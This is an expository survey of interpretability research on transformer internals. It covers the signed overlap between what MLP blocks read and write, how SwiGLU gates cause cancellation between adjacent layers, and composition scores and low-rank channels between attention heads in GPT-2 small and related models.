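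## What MLP blocks write and read in language models

MLP blocks hold most of the weights in a typical language model. Each block reads from the residual stream and adds its result back to it, so its inputs and outputs share a space and their overlap can be positive or negative. The scores based on singular vectors discard this sign. Two 2026 papers keep it and find that the overlap is mostly negative, meaning that MLP blocks mostly write in directions opposite to those they read. A third paper reports that adjacent MLPs align early in training but stay aligned only in models with one of the two common MLP designs.

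### GELU and SwiGLU blocks

The older design, found in GPT-2 and Pythia, has two matrices. If z is the normalized stream vector of a token, the block adds

W_out · GELU(W_in z)

to the stream. The newer design has three matrices and multiplies two signals entry by entry (⊙):

W_down · (SiLU(W_gate z) ⊙ W_up z).

*GLU Variants Improve Transformer* (2020) proposed this second form, called SwiGLU, along with several other gated variants. *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026) notes that SwiGLU is now standard in open models such as Llama 3, Qwen 3 and Kimi K2.

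GELU(t) is t times the probability that a standard normal number falls below t, and SiLU(t) is t/(1 + e^(−t)). Both functions are close to t for large positive inputs and close to zero for very negative ones. In between, they dip to −0.17 for GELU and −0.28 for SiLU. The dip matters more in SwiGLU, where SiLU's output multiplies a second signal and can reverse its sign.

Each hidden channel, or neuron, has a writer v, the column of W_out or W_down that it adds to the stream. Its reader is the stream direction it responds to. In a GELU block, the weights give one reader per channel, the row k of W_in. In a SwiGLU block there are two, the row k of W_up and the row g of W_gate. If z changes by a small amount δ, the channel's contribution changes by

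- GELU block: φ′(k·z) (k·δ) v
- SwiGLU block: [φ(g·z) (k·δ) + φ′(g·z) (k·z) (g·δ)] v

where φ is the activation and φ′ its slope. The factor in front of v is the inner product of δ with the channel's effective reader. In a GELU block the effective reader is k times a slope, and the slope is positive for any input above about −0.75. In a SwiGLU block, k is multiplied by the value of the activation, which is negative whenever g·z is negative.

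### Inside one block and between two

In a GELU block, W_in writes to the hidden space and W_out reads from it. Balancedness predicts that the two matrices overlap there, though Yunis found a close match in a transformer only under very strong weight decay. Readers and writers, however, both lie in the residual stream, so comparing them means comparing the input side of W_in with the output side of W_out. Balancedness doesn't constrain the angle between them. For example, W_out = W_inᵀ and W_out = −W_inᵀ are both perfectly balanced, and applying the same rotation to all the writers preserves that balance.

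One can measure write-read overlap or same-side continuity between adjacent blocks, or compare the vectors that the two blocks add to the residual stream for a given token. These vectors depend on the input, so their overlap can change even when the weights stay the same.

#### What the sign adds

Suppose a block responds only to the direction e₁ and writes only along e₁, with strength 0.5. The stream's component along e₁ grows to 1.5 times its size if the writer is e₁ and shrinks to half if the writer is −e₁. The absolute cosine between reader and writer is 1 in both cases.

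The SVD keeps this information. Flipping the sign of a left singular vector of a matrix J requires flipping the matching right one, so the sign of uᵢᵀvᵢ is well defined. The sum of σᵢuᵢᵀvᵢ equals the trace of J, the sum of its diagonal entries. If the trace is negative, the output of J has a negative component along its input, on average over input directions. The sign of the overlap between singular vectors of two different matrices is arbitrary, so a signed comparison between layers needs vectors with a fixed sign, such as the ones the layers add to the residual stream.

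For random directions, signed cosines average zero, with a standard deviation of 0.036 in a 768-dimensional stream.

### Readers and their own writers

A channel's reader and writer are paired only by their shared hidden index. Moving the writers to other channels changes what the block computes but keeps every reader, every writer, and the subspaces they span, so it would not change any stream-side subspace score. *Reader-Writer Coupling in Transformer MLPs* (Oh, Ahn and Yu, 2026) uses this fact as the basis for a test.

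They compare the block's residual Jacobian J with its own transpose:

C(J) = ⟨J, Jᵀ⟩ / ‖J‖²_F.

The score is 1 if J is symmetric, −1 if it is antisymmetric, and near 0 if J and its transpose are unrelated. A permutation test keeps all readers and writers but reassigns the writers to random channels 999 times, recomputing the score each time.

In a three-channel example, the effective readers are e₁, e₂ and e₃ and the writers are −e₁, −e₂ and −e₃. J is then −I within the space they span, C is 1 and the trace is −3. Shifting the writers cyclically by one channel changes both C and the trace to 0. Flipping the signs of the original writers instead gives J = I, with C still 1 but a trace of +3. The symmetry score therefore detects a special pairing but not its direction. To measure the direction, Oh and colleagues average the inner product of each writer with its channel's effective reader over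 inputs. These averages sum to the trace of the average Jacobian.

#### Trained pairings and random ones

The experiments covered GELU transformers with 29, 124 and 405 million parameters, trained on web text with at least three seeds per size, as well as released GPT-2, Pythia and OLMo-1B models. Every trained model tested against random reassignments scored higher than all of them, while untrained models fell within the random range. Restricting the reassignment to channels with similar reader activity and writer length left 99% of the gap in the 124-million-parameter models, so a shared bias toward busy channels can't explain it.

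However, we can learn little about language from the gap alone. It persisted in small models trained on randomly shuffled tokens and also appeared in a simple autoencoder for handwritten digits. It may generally arise when training updates two matrices together.

In the 405-million-parameter models, the writer pointed against the reader in 83% of channels, compared with half at initialization. Among the sixteen most strongly coupled channels of each block, the share was 98.5%. These strong opposed channels didn't form in the models trained on shuffled text. Keeping the order within eight-token chunks restored about four fifths of their total strength, so the effect needs predictable text but not long contexts.

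#### How broad the push-back is

To measure the channels' combined effect, Oh and colleagues took the symmetric part of the average Jacobian, S = (J + Jᵀ)/2. If S has a negative eigenvalue, changing the block's input along the corresponding eigenvector changes its output partly in the opposite direction. In blocks 5 to 21 of the 24-block models, negative eigenvalues accounted for more than 90% of the sum of squared eigenvalues, compared with half after random reassignment.

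They summarize this as pushing back "along most directions". That also holds by count, but by a smaller margin, with 52% to 84% of the eigenvalues negative in the first nineteen blocks. The negative eigenvalues are also larger in magnitude. Through the middle of the stack, only about a third of the symmetry came from channels that write against the direction they read, and the rest came from pairs of channels that each read what the other writes.

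Even when an MLP block's response opposes a small change δ in the residual stream, the change can still grow. The skip connection turns δ into δ + Jδ, whose squared length is ‖δ‖² + 2δᵀSδ + ‖Jδ‖². The middle term is negative in this case, but the last term is never negative and can outweigh it.

#### Permuted writers

In one experiment on the smallest models, Oh and colleagues permuted the writers partway through training and then continued it. Each writer turned towards the writer its new reader had previously been paired with, while the readers barely moved. When they permuted the readers instead, the writers again turned to match them. After all but the latest of four permutations, the loss ended within 0.004 nats (natural-logarithm units of prediction error) of its value in an undisturbed run, but the writers had only reached cosines of 0.2 to 0.6 with the originals. Training evidently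 favours particular pairings, but the model doesn't need one exact pairing to predict well. Oh and colleagues leave open why training favours opposed pairings.

### Closed gates reverse the effect of the weights

In the two larger sizes of GELU model that Oh and colleagues trained, the weights alone gave the right sign for 96% to 99% of channels, but in gated models the weights can be badly misleading. In the first block of OLMo-1B, which uses SwiGLU, the weights k and v point against each other in only 0.5% of channels, while the effective reader points against the writer in 99.5%.

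The SwiGLU formula explains the reversal. Suppose a channel's k and v both equal e₁, and its gate row g is perpendicular to e₁. If g·z = 1, the gate is open, SiLU gives 0.73, and the channel amplifies changes along e₁. If g·z = −1, the gate is nominally closed, but SiLU gives −0.27, so the channel subtracts 27% of any change along e₁. A channel whose gate is closed on most inputs therefore usually shrinks changes along the direction it reads, even though k and v point the same way. With ReLU instead of SiLU, a closed gate would give exactly zero.

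A GELU block has no similar mechanism. With k = v = e₁, it pushes back only where the slope of GELU is negative, and that slope never falls below −0.13. A GELU block can push back strongly only if its writer vectors point against their reader vectors.

### Cancellation between adjacent layers

An MLP whose output opposes whatever it reads will also oppose the previous layer's output. In 2025, Patrawala and colleagues reported that the vectors adjacent layers add to the residual stream have an average cosine of about −0.2 in five of seven model families. They suggested that one layer adds candidate features and the next removes the unsuitable ones. In *Closed Gates Leak*, Dam and Gopalakrishnan (2026) tested whether the next layer specifically targets the previous layer's output.

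#### Measuring the cosine

Here, a layer's write means its total contribution to the residual stream, from attention and MLP together. The cosine between adjacent layers' writes is averaged over tokens. The "controlled" cosine leaves out the first token and the five coordinates with the largest average size, and subtracts each layer's average write. The average covers layers from about one eighth to five eighths of the network's depth.

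With the controls, the cosine changes from +0.08 to −0.05 in Phi-3-mini and from −0.22 to +0.06 in ProSparse-7B, a version of Llama 2 retrained with ReLU. Subtracting the average alone changes the sign in both models. A component common to all tokens can therefore look like cooperation or cancellation, depending on its direction.

The controlled cosine compares what two layers write. Dam and Gopalakrishnan also report a read–write cosine, which compares the input and output weights of a single neuron. The two cosines can have opposite signs.

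#### What the next layer would have written anyway

Let v now stand for the previous layer's whole write, and v̂ for its direction. They run the next layer's MLP once as usual and once with v removed from its input. The difference along v̂ is the damping D, the amount by which the MLP writes less along v because v is present. The remainder is what the layer writes along v̂ anyway, partly through attention (A) and partly through the MLP (C). In units of the length of v, the next layer's output along v̂ is

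A + C − D,

and it opposes the previous write when D is larger than A + C. In Llama-3.2-1B, A + C is 0.25 and D is 0.50, so the next layer removes about a quarter of the previous write on average.

| Model | MLP design | Read–write cosine in a neuron (median) | Written anyway, A + C | Damping D | Controlled cosine between adjacent writes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160m | GELU | −0.36 | 0.20 | 0.36 | −0.16 |
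| GPT-2 | GELU | −0.10 | 0.32 | 0.14 | +0.15 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | SwiGLU | +0.37 | 0.25 | 0.50 | −0.22 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | SwiGLU | +0.31 | 0.15 | 0.34 | −0.18 |
| OLMo-1B | SwiGLU | +0.04 | 0.14 | 0.32 | −0.17 |
| TinyLlama-1.1B | SwiGLU | +0.36 | 0.14 | 0.15 | −0.03 |
| ReluLLaMA-7B | gated, ReLU | +0.30 | 0.08 | −0.01 | +0.07 |

Pythia-160m and Qwen2.5-0.5B damp the previous write about equally, although their neurons have read–write cosines of opposite sign. In Pythia, the damping comes from active neurons whose output weights oppose their input weights. In the ten gated models without ReLU, most or all of it comes from neurons with aligned weights and closed gates. Between 62% and 83% of the gates are closed at a typical token, so this kind of damping can occur often. ReluLLaMA-7B keeps the aligned weights, but its closed gates output zero and its damping disappears.

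None of the pretrained gated models has the same shape as Pythia-160m (12 layers and a 768-dimensional stream), so the contrast with Pythia also includes differences in size, training data and the arrangement of attention and MLP, which run side by side in Pythia. Oh and colleagues provide the closest to a matched comparison, with GELU and SwiGLU models that have 12 layers, 768 dimensions and almost equal parameter counts. Both designs passed the reassignment test in every seed, but the gap with SwiGLU was only about a third as large as with GELU. SwiGLU multiplies two signals, which may slow the coupling. *Learning Less Is More* (2026) argues that a gated block weakens a feature until both of the block's branches have aligned with it.

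#### The damping isn't aimed at the previous layer

If the next layer were correcting its predecessor, it should damp the predecessor's write at the same token more than other writes. In all ten gated models, it damped the predecessor's write at a different token slightly more. Damping along the controlled write was within 9% of damping along a random direction in nine of the ten models and 20% higher in Phi-3-mini. MLPs two layers further on still damped a write 90% to 95% as strongly as the adjacent MLP did.

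A clearly negative cosine between adjacent layers can arise without any special match between their directions. For example, if the next MLP's Jacobian were −0.25·I, it would remove a quarter of anything written to the stream. But its singular values would all be equal and its singular vectors arbitrary, so their subspace overlap with the previous layer would be at chance. Real MLPs aren't this uniform, and amplify between a fifth and two fifths of directions. Still, the example may help explain how Llama 3.1 8B can show clear cancellation even though Fernando and Guitchounts found write-read overlap barely above chance in its residual Jacobians.

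#### Removing the leak

Dam and Gopalakrishnan then continued training Qwen2.5-0.5B on 249 million tokens while gradually scaling the negative part of its SiLU activation to zero. The cosine between adjacent writes rose from −0.18 to +0.02, while in runs with an unchanged activation it ended at −0.17. Results were nearly the same across three seeds. In one run with Llama-3.2-1B, the final cosine was +0.15, compared with −0.18 in the control.

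This is the strongest causal evidence in the three papers, because the two versions of each model had the same starting weights and training batches. But the altered models also predicted text less well, with perplexity about 18% higher than the control for Qwen and 41% higher for Llama, so they differed from the controls in more than cancellation. It is unclear whether a model that never had the leak would learn to cancel in another way. Gated models with 51 million parameters, trained from scratch without the negative part, had about a third of the usual damping, but the ordinary version didn't cancel at that scale either.

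### Is the activation function decisive?

*Reader-Writer Coupling* and *Closed Gates Leak* agree that GELU and SwiGLU blocks both tend to oppose their inputs, but that SwiGLU blocks can do so with weights that appear to reinforce them. Dam and Gopalakrishnan found that gated MLPs contract 62% to 78% of directions, which is within the range that Oh and colleagues found for GELU.

The two studies differ on how much of the push-back in middle layers depends on closed gates. When Oh and colleagues scaled the negative gate values towards zero, the share of opposed channels fell in the first block, but the middle layers kept most of their opposed channels. In Dam and Gopalakrishnan's measurements, closed gates accounted for essentially all of the average damping in seven of ten models, and for two thirds in OLMo-1B. The methods may explain part of this difference, because a count of opposed channels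 weights weak and strong channels equally, whereas the damping adds up their strengths.

*Common Origins, Divergent Destinations* gives the activation function a larger role. According to its abstract, the dominant directions of adjacent layers' MLP transformations align early in training in six models from four families. The alignment starts at the output and spreads towards the input. The GELU models (Pythia and BLOOM) keep it in their weights, while the SwiGLU models (OLMo-2 and TinyLlama) gradually lose it, an outcome the abstract calls "architecturally determined".

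The abstract gives no formula, chance level or scores, so it's unclear whether "dominant MLP transformation directions" refers to write-read overlap or same-side continuity, and how much alignment is lost. The comparison between model families also doesn't isolate the effect of the activation function. Pythia was trained on about 300 billion tokens and TinyLlama on 3 trillion, so an alignment that fades slowly would have had ten times as long to fade in TinyLlama. OLMo-2 also normalizes the output of its MLPs, unlike the other SwiGLU models discussed here. If the alignment means same-side continuity, SwiGLU doesn't always eliminate it, because Jeong and colleagues found plenty of it in the gate, up and down matrices of the fully trained Llama-3.1-8B.

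TinyLlama appears in two of the studies, which allows a limited check. While its adjacent layers lost their alignment, the median read–write cosine within its neurons rose from +0.17 to +0.36, so the loss was not a general decay of structure in its MLP weights. A change in the weights also need not weaken the interaction between layers. In OLMo-1B, the read–write cosine went from −0.30 to +0.04 as training continued, but adjacent layers kept cancelling throughout, at first because of opposed weights and later because of closed gates. A measure based on weights alone would have shown the opposition disappearing but missed the continued cancellation.

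Adjacent layers reportedly align from the output backwards, but the pairing within blocks also doesn't consistently develop in that order. It did in five GPT-2 models that differ only in their random seed, where the strongest channels became opposed in the deepest blocks first. In Oh and colleagues' own 405-million-parameter models, the first block led, and in Pythia the output block was the last to develop a special pairing. Pythia is one of the families where adjacent layers reportedly align from the output backwards, so its two kinds of overlap probably develop separately. Tracking both kinds through training in the matched GELU and SwiGLU models would test the effect of the activation function more fairly than any comparison between model families.

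## Attention heads that read what earlier heads wrote

MLP blocks damp most of what earlier layers wrote, regardless of which layer wrote it, but attention heads can be far more selective. In GPT-2 small, a few heads pass specific signals to particular later heads, sometimes several layers away. These connections are hard to see in averages over whole layers, so researchers compare heads one pair at a time.

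### The two effective matrices of a head

A head's four weight matrices affect its output only through two products, which also appear in the conservation laws. The query-key matrix W_QK = W_QᵀW_K determines where the head attends, and the value-output matrix W_OV = W_OW_V determines what it copies. In GPT-2 small, both are 768 × 768 with rank at most 64.

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) distinguished three ways a later head can read an earlier head's output. Let W be the earlier head's value-output matrix.

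| Route | Product | What the earlier output changes |
|---|---|---|
| Query composition | W_QKᵀ W | what the attending token matches with |
| Key composition | W_QK W | which tokens it matches |
| Value composition | W_OV W | what the later head copies onward |

Each route depends on how much the directions the earlier head writes to overlap with the directions the later head reads from. The earlier head writes along the left singular vectors of W. The later head reads along the right singular vectors of its own matrix, except for queries, where it reads along the left singular vectors because queries enter W_QK from the left.

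An attention head can read what a head in any earlier layer wrote, because each head's output stays in the residual stream. Of the 9,504 pairs of heads in different layers of GPT-2 small, only 1,584 are in adjacent layers.

Induction heads, which continue a sequence that appeared earlier in the text, show why the overlap matters. Suppose a text contains "Harry Potter" and later "Harry" again. At "Potter", a previous-token head writes information about "Harry" into the stream. A later induction head reads this into its key at "Potter". Its query at the second "Harry" matches that key, so it attends to "Potter" and predicts it as the next word. This works only if the induction head's keys read the directions that the previous-token head writes.

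### The composition score

To measure such connections, Elhage and colleagues defined the composition score

C = ‖RW‖_F / (‖R‖_F ‖W‖_F),

where R is the later head's matrix for the route in question. They subtracted the average score of random matrices of the same shapes. In a two-layer model without MLPs, their original diagram showed substantial composition only through keys, and only with one first-layer head. A bug had distorted these scores by moving a matrix from one end of the product to the other, which preserves the trace but not the Frobenius norm. In the corrected diagram that connection remains, but two of the induction heads also read from a head that attends to the last several tokens.

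For rank-one matrices, the score is simply the write-read cosine. Take W = 5·abᵀ and R = 2·cvᵀ, where a, b, c and v are unit vectors. Then RW = 10(vᵀa)cbᵀ, and dividing its norm by 5 · 2 leaves C = |vᵀa|. With more directions, the singular values act as weights. Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, proves that

C² = Σₖ,ₗ pₖ qₗ ⟨vₖ, aₗ⟩²,

where pₖ is the share of R's total σ² along its reading direction vₖ, and qₗ is the share of W's along its writing direction aₗ. For the matched pair from the linear theory, with singular values 5 and 2 in both layers, C² is (25² + 4²)/29², so C is 0.87. For the turned pair it is 0.49. With random orientations, C² averages exactly 1/d for any singular values, so chance in GPT-2 small's 768-dimensional stream is a score of about 0.036.

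The matched pair scores less than 1 because only rank-one pairs can reach 1. If two heads have r equal singular values and use exactly the same r directions, C is 1/√r, or 0.125 for r = 64. Two rank-one heads whose directions are 83 degrees apart would get the same score. Low-rank heads can also score high because of one dominant direction, even if the whole network shares that direction.

High-rank heads have the opposite problem, because a narrow connection between them can be hard to detect. Suppose two heads each have 64 equal singular values, share one direction perfectly and are otherwise random. The shared direction raises C only from 0.036 to 0.039. This increase is about eight standard deviations for random subspaces, but trained heads often deviate further from chance for other reasons.

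### Low-rank channels in GPT-2 small

In *Talking Heads*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024) found that the composition scores of heads already known to work together were not reliably higher than those of random pairs. Earlier research had identified these heads by tracing how GPT-2 small predicts "Anna" after "Anna and Ben went to the shop. Ben gave a drink to". A duplicate-token head detects the repeated name, and inhibition heads pass this on to a mover head, which then attends less to "Ben" and copies "Anna".

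Merullo and colleagues then split the matrices into their singular components, σᵢuᵢvᵢᵀ, and scored each one separately. A component has rank one, so its singular value cancels from the score and weak components count as much as strong ones. In each inhibition head, one component now stood out for how well it matched the mover head. In head 8.6 (layer 8, head 6), that component scored five standard deviations above the mean of the head's 64 components, whereas the largest of 64 random normal numbers is typically about 2.3 above. Two components connected the duplicate-token head 3.0 to the inhibition heads, which are four or more layers later.

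Several interventions showed that these channels matter to the model:

- Deleting the best-matching component from a single inhibition head usually weakened the mover head's preference for the correct name by 7% to 14%. Head 7.3 was an exception, with little effect.
- When each inhibition head kept only its best-matching component, the preference fell from about 0.7 to 0.3, where 1 means full attention to the correct name. When each head kept only its strongest component, the preference fell to 0.04.
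- Replacing an inhibition head's output with a multiple of the matching component's writing direction could make the mover head avoid either the first or the second name, depending on the sign and size of the multiple. Random heads and other components had no such effect.

The mover head mainly used a different direction from the one that an inhibition head wrote most strongly, so any score based on leading singular vectors would have missed the channel.

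The same channel also affects how well the model recalls lists. Merullo and colleagues gave the model a list of objects, repeated all but one in a different order, and had it name the missing one. Adjusting three inhibition components raised accuracy from 64% to 86% with three objects. They chose the adjustment according to the position of the correct answer, so the gain shows that the channel can steer attention, but not that the model could have made the adjustment itself.

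These results come from small models, GPT-2 small and Pythia-160m, and the search began with a known circuit. The search also failed for key composition, as no component stood out between a previous-token head and an induction head, the kind of connection that Elhage and colleagues had found with the whole-matrix score. This may be because the signals need different numbers of dimensions. An inhibition head has to convey little more than "first" or "second", while a previous-token head has to convey which of about 50,000 tokens it attended to.

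### Later tests of whole heads

Two papers from 2026 again compare whole heads, but in different ways. In *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*, Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026) drop the singular values and compute ‖UᵀU′‖²_F, where U and U′ are orthonormal bases for the subspace one head writes to and the subspace another reads from through its queries, keys or values. This is the subspace overlap multiplied by the head dimension. Because it uses W_Q and W_K separately, it also works for models with rotary embeddings.

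In GPT-2 small, subspace overlap and the composition score ranked head pairs similarly overall, with rank correlations of 0.84 to 0.89, but the correlations were only −0.25 to 0.19 among pairs in the top 3% of either score. Yamagiwa and colleagues tested how well high-scoring pairs identified the 36 heads with known roles in the name task. The average precision-recall score was 0.40 for subspace overlap and 0.27 for the composition score, and subspace overlap also did better on average in BLOOM-560M and Qwen2-0.5B. Dropping the weights could help because the useful channels often lie along weaker singular directions. However, a head counts as correct in this test if it has any role in the task, so the results don't show whether the paired heads exchange information.

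Wang keeps the singular values but compares each score with its exact chance distribution, in seven models of up to 6.9 billion parameters. In GPT-2 small, 55% of head pairs scored at least two standard deviations above chance for key composition, and 34% scored at least two below. For value composition, 25% were that far above chance and 65% were that far below. In untrained models, only 2% to 3% of pairs were that far from chance on either side.

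Many of these deviations may be small. The median above-chance key pair in GPT-2 small scored 16 standard deviations above chance, which would put C² only about a third above chance if both heads had 64 equal singular values. Uneven singular values would make the difference larger. Wang therefore also compared each pair with others of the same kind at the same distance between layers. By this stricter test, 1,051 of 28,512 possible connections stood out, with a median distance of five layers. Every induction head had its highest key-composition score with the previous-token head 4.11, so the whole-matrix score can detect the connection for which Merullo and colleagues found no single channel.

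Clustering these connections produced a group of 30 heads that included all five known induction heads. Replacing the outputs of all 30 with their averages removed 94.7% of the model's ability to copy repeated random sequences, compared with 60.8% for the five induction heads alone and 1.9% for matched random groups. Wang chose this group because it contained the induction heads, so much of the effect was predictable. The gap between 60.8% and 94.7% is better evidence that the weights can be used to find other heads that contribute to copying.

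Weights show which connections are possible, but not which ones the model uses on a given input. *Every Component Is a Lookup* (2026) provides a partial cross-check by ranking connections in GPT-2 small on actual prompts. Inhibition heads rank among the main inputs to mover heads, and previous-token heads among the main inputs to induction heads.

A single head may also be the wrong unit of analysis. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) decomposes a language model's attention weights into learned parts without assigning them to heads in advance, and most of the query and key parts have nonzero weights in every head. This is only weak evidence that computations are spread across heads, but if a channel is spread over several heads, it might not stand out in any pairwise score.

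### Do singular vectors correspond to features?

Merullo and colleagues could interpret their channels because individual components happened to carry one signal each. *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features* (Franco, Loughridge and Crovella, 2026) examines when to expect this. It defines a feature as a direction in the residual stream that represents a concept and has some function in the model.

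They consider a head that should attend to a token exactly when feature x is present in the query token and feature y in the key token. If the columns of X and Y are all the features that can occur in the two tokens, the trained W_QK has rank one, with singular vectors

u ∝ (XXᵀ)⁻¹x,  v ∝ (YYᵀ)⁻¹y.

The singular vectors match x and y exactly if the features are spread evenly in all directions, so that XXᵀ and YYᵀ are multiples of the identity. They match approximately if the features overlap little.

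In a toy model that learned its features and the head together, features that mattered to the head became perpendicular to the other features. This allowed 20 pairs of features to align with 20 pairs of singular vectors at once. When Franco and colleagues instead used fixed features, as unevenly spread as they estimated GPT-2's to be, the mean cosine stayed above 0.75. If a head needs more features than it has dimensions, some must share singular vectors.

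#### Indirect tests in GPT-2 and Pythia

In real models the true features are unknown, so Franco and colleagues tested a consequence. The attention score splits into one term per singular component:

rᵀW_QK s = Σₖ σₖ (rᵀuₖ)(vₖᵀs).

If singular vectors match features and a token pair contains only a few relevant features, a few terms should account for most of the score. Franco and colleagues measured each attended token's score relative to the average of the other tokens. By the end of training, one to four terms were typically enough to reach this relative score for heads in Pythia-160m's circuit for the name task. Most of the heads they tested in GPT-2 also needed only a few terms. In Pythia, randomly rotating the singular vectors while keeping the singular values removed the trend towards fewer large terms, so a few large singular values don't explain the trend. The largest terms often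 corresponded to some of the smallest singular values.

Counting terms can make it seem that fewer matter than actually do, because terms can cancel. For example, if the terms are 5, 4, −4 and −3, the total is 2, and the first term alone exceeds it. Sparsity is also only indirect evidence of features. Franco and colleagues acknowledge that some singular vectors may instead match directions that many features share.

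#### Reading meaning into an overlap

The formula for u also shows why heads can communicate well without perfect overlap. Suppose an earlier head writes the feature x = (1, 0), and the stream also carries an unrelated feature (0.6, 0.8). The later head's reading direction is then (0.8, −0.6). This direction is perpendicular to the unrelated feature, so that feature doesn't affect what the head reads, but the direction's cosine with x is only 0.8. Reading along x would give perfect overlap but would let the unrelated feature interfere.

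A high overlap doesn't show what a connection does, either. It can help researchers choose where to intervene, but they need the intervention to establish the function. Merullo and colleagues found that a component of head 8.3 matched the mover head's query-key matrix better than any component of the other earlier heads, and they suspected that it marks relevant words for copying. But adding its writing direction to the stream raised the mover head's average attention to those words only from 9% to 12%, and the effect varied between examples.

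### Strong pairs in weakly coupled layers

A few heads can be strongly connected even when the overlap between whole layers is near chance. For each route, one can stack the reading matrices of all heads in one layer and place the writing matrices of all heads in another side by side. The squared composition score of these two large matrices is exactly the average of the squared scores of all head pairs, weighted by the heads' squared norms.

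Two layers of GPT-2 small have 144 such pairs. If all heads have equal norms and one pair scores 0.2 while the rest score at chance, the whole layers score 0.040 instead of 0.036. Even this small excess disappears if the other pairs' squared scores are about a fifth below chance. Wang found that many pairs in trained models score below chance, which suggests that such cancellation is realistic.

The near-chance overlap that Fernando and Guitchounts measured between Llama blocks is even less informative about these channels. They passed each token through a block by itself, so queries and keys had no effect on their Jacobians. Inhibition heads connect to the mover head through queries, and previous-token heads connect to induction heads through keys. A block Jacobian computed this way can't detect either connection, however strong the overlap.
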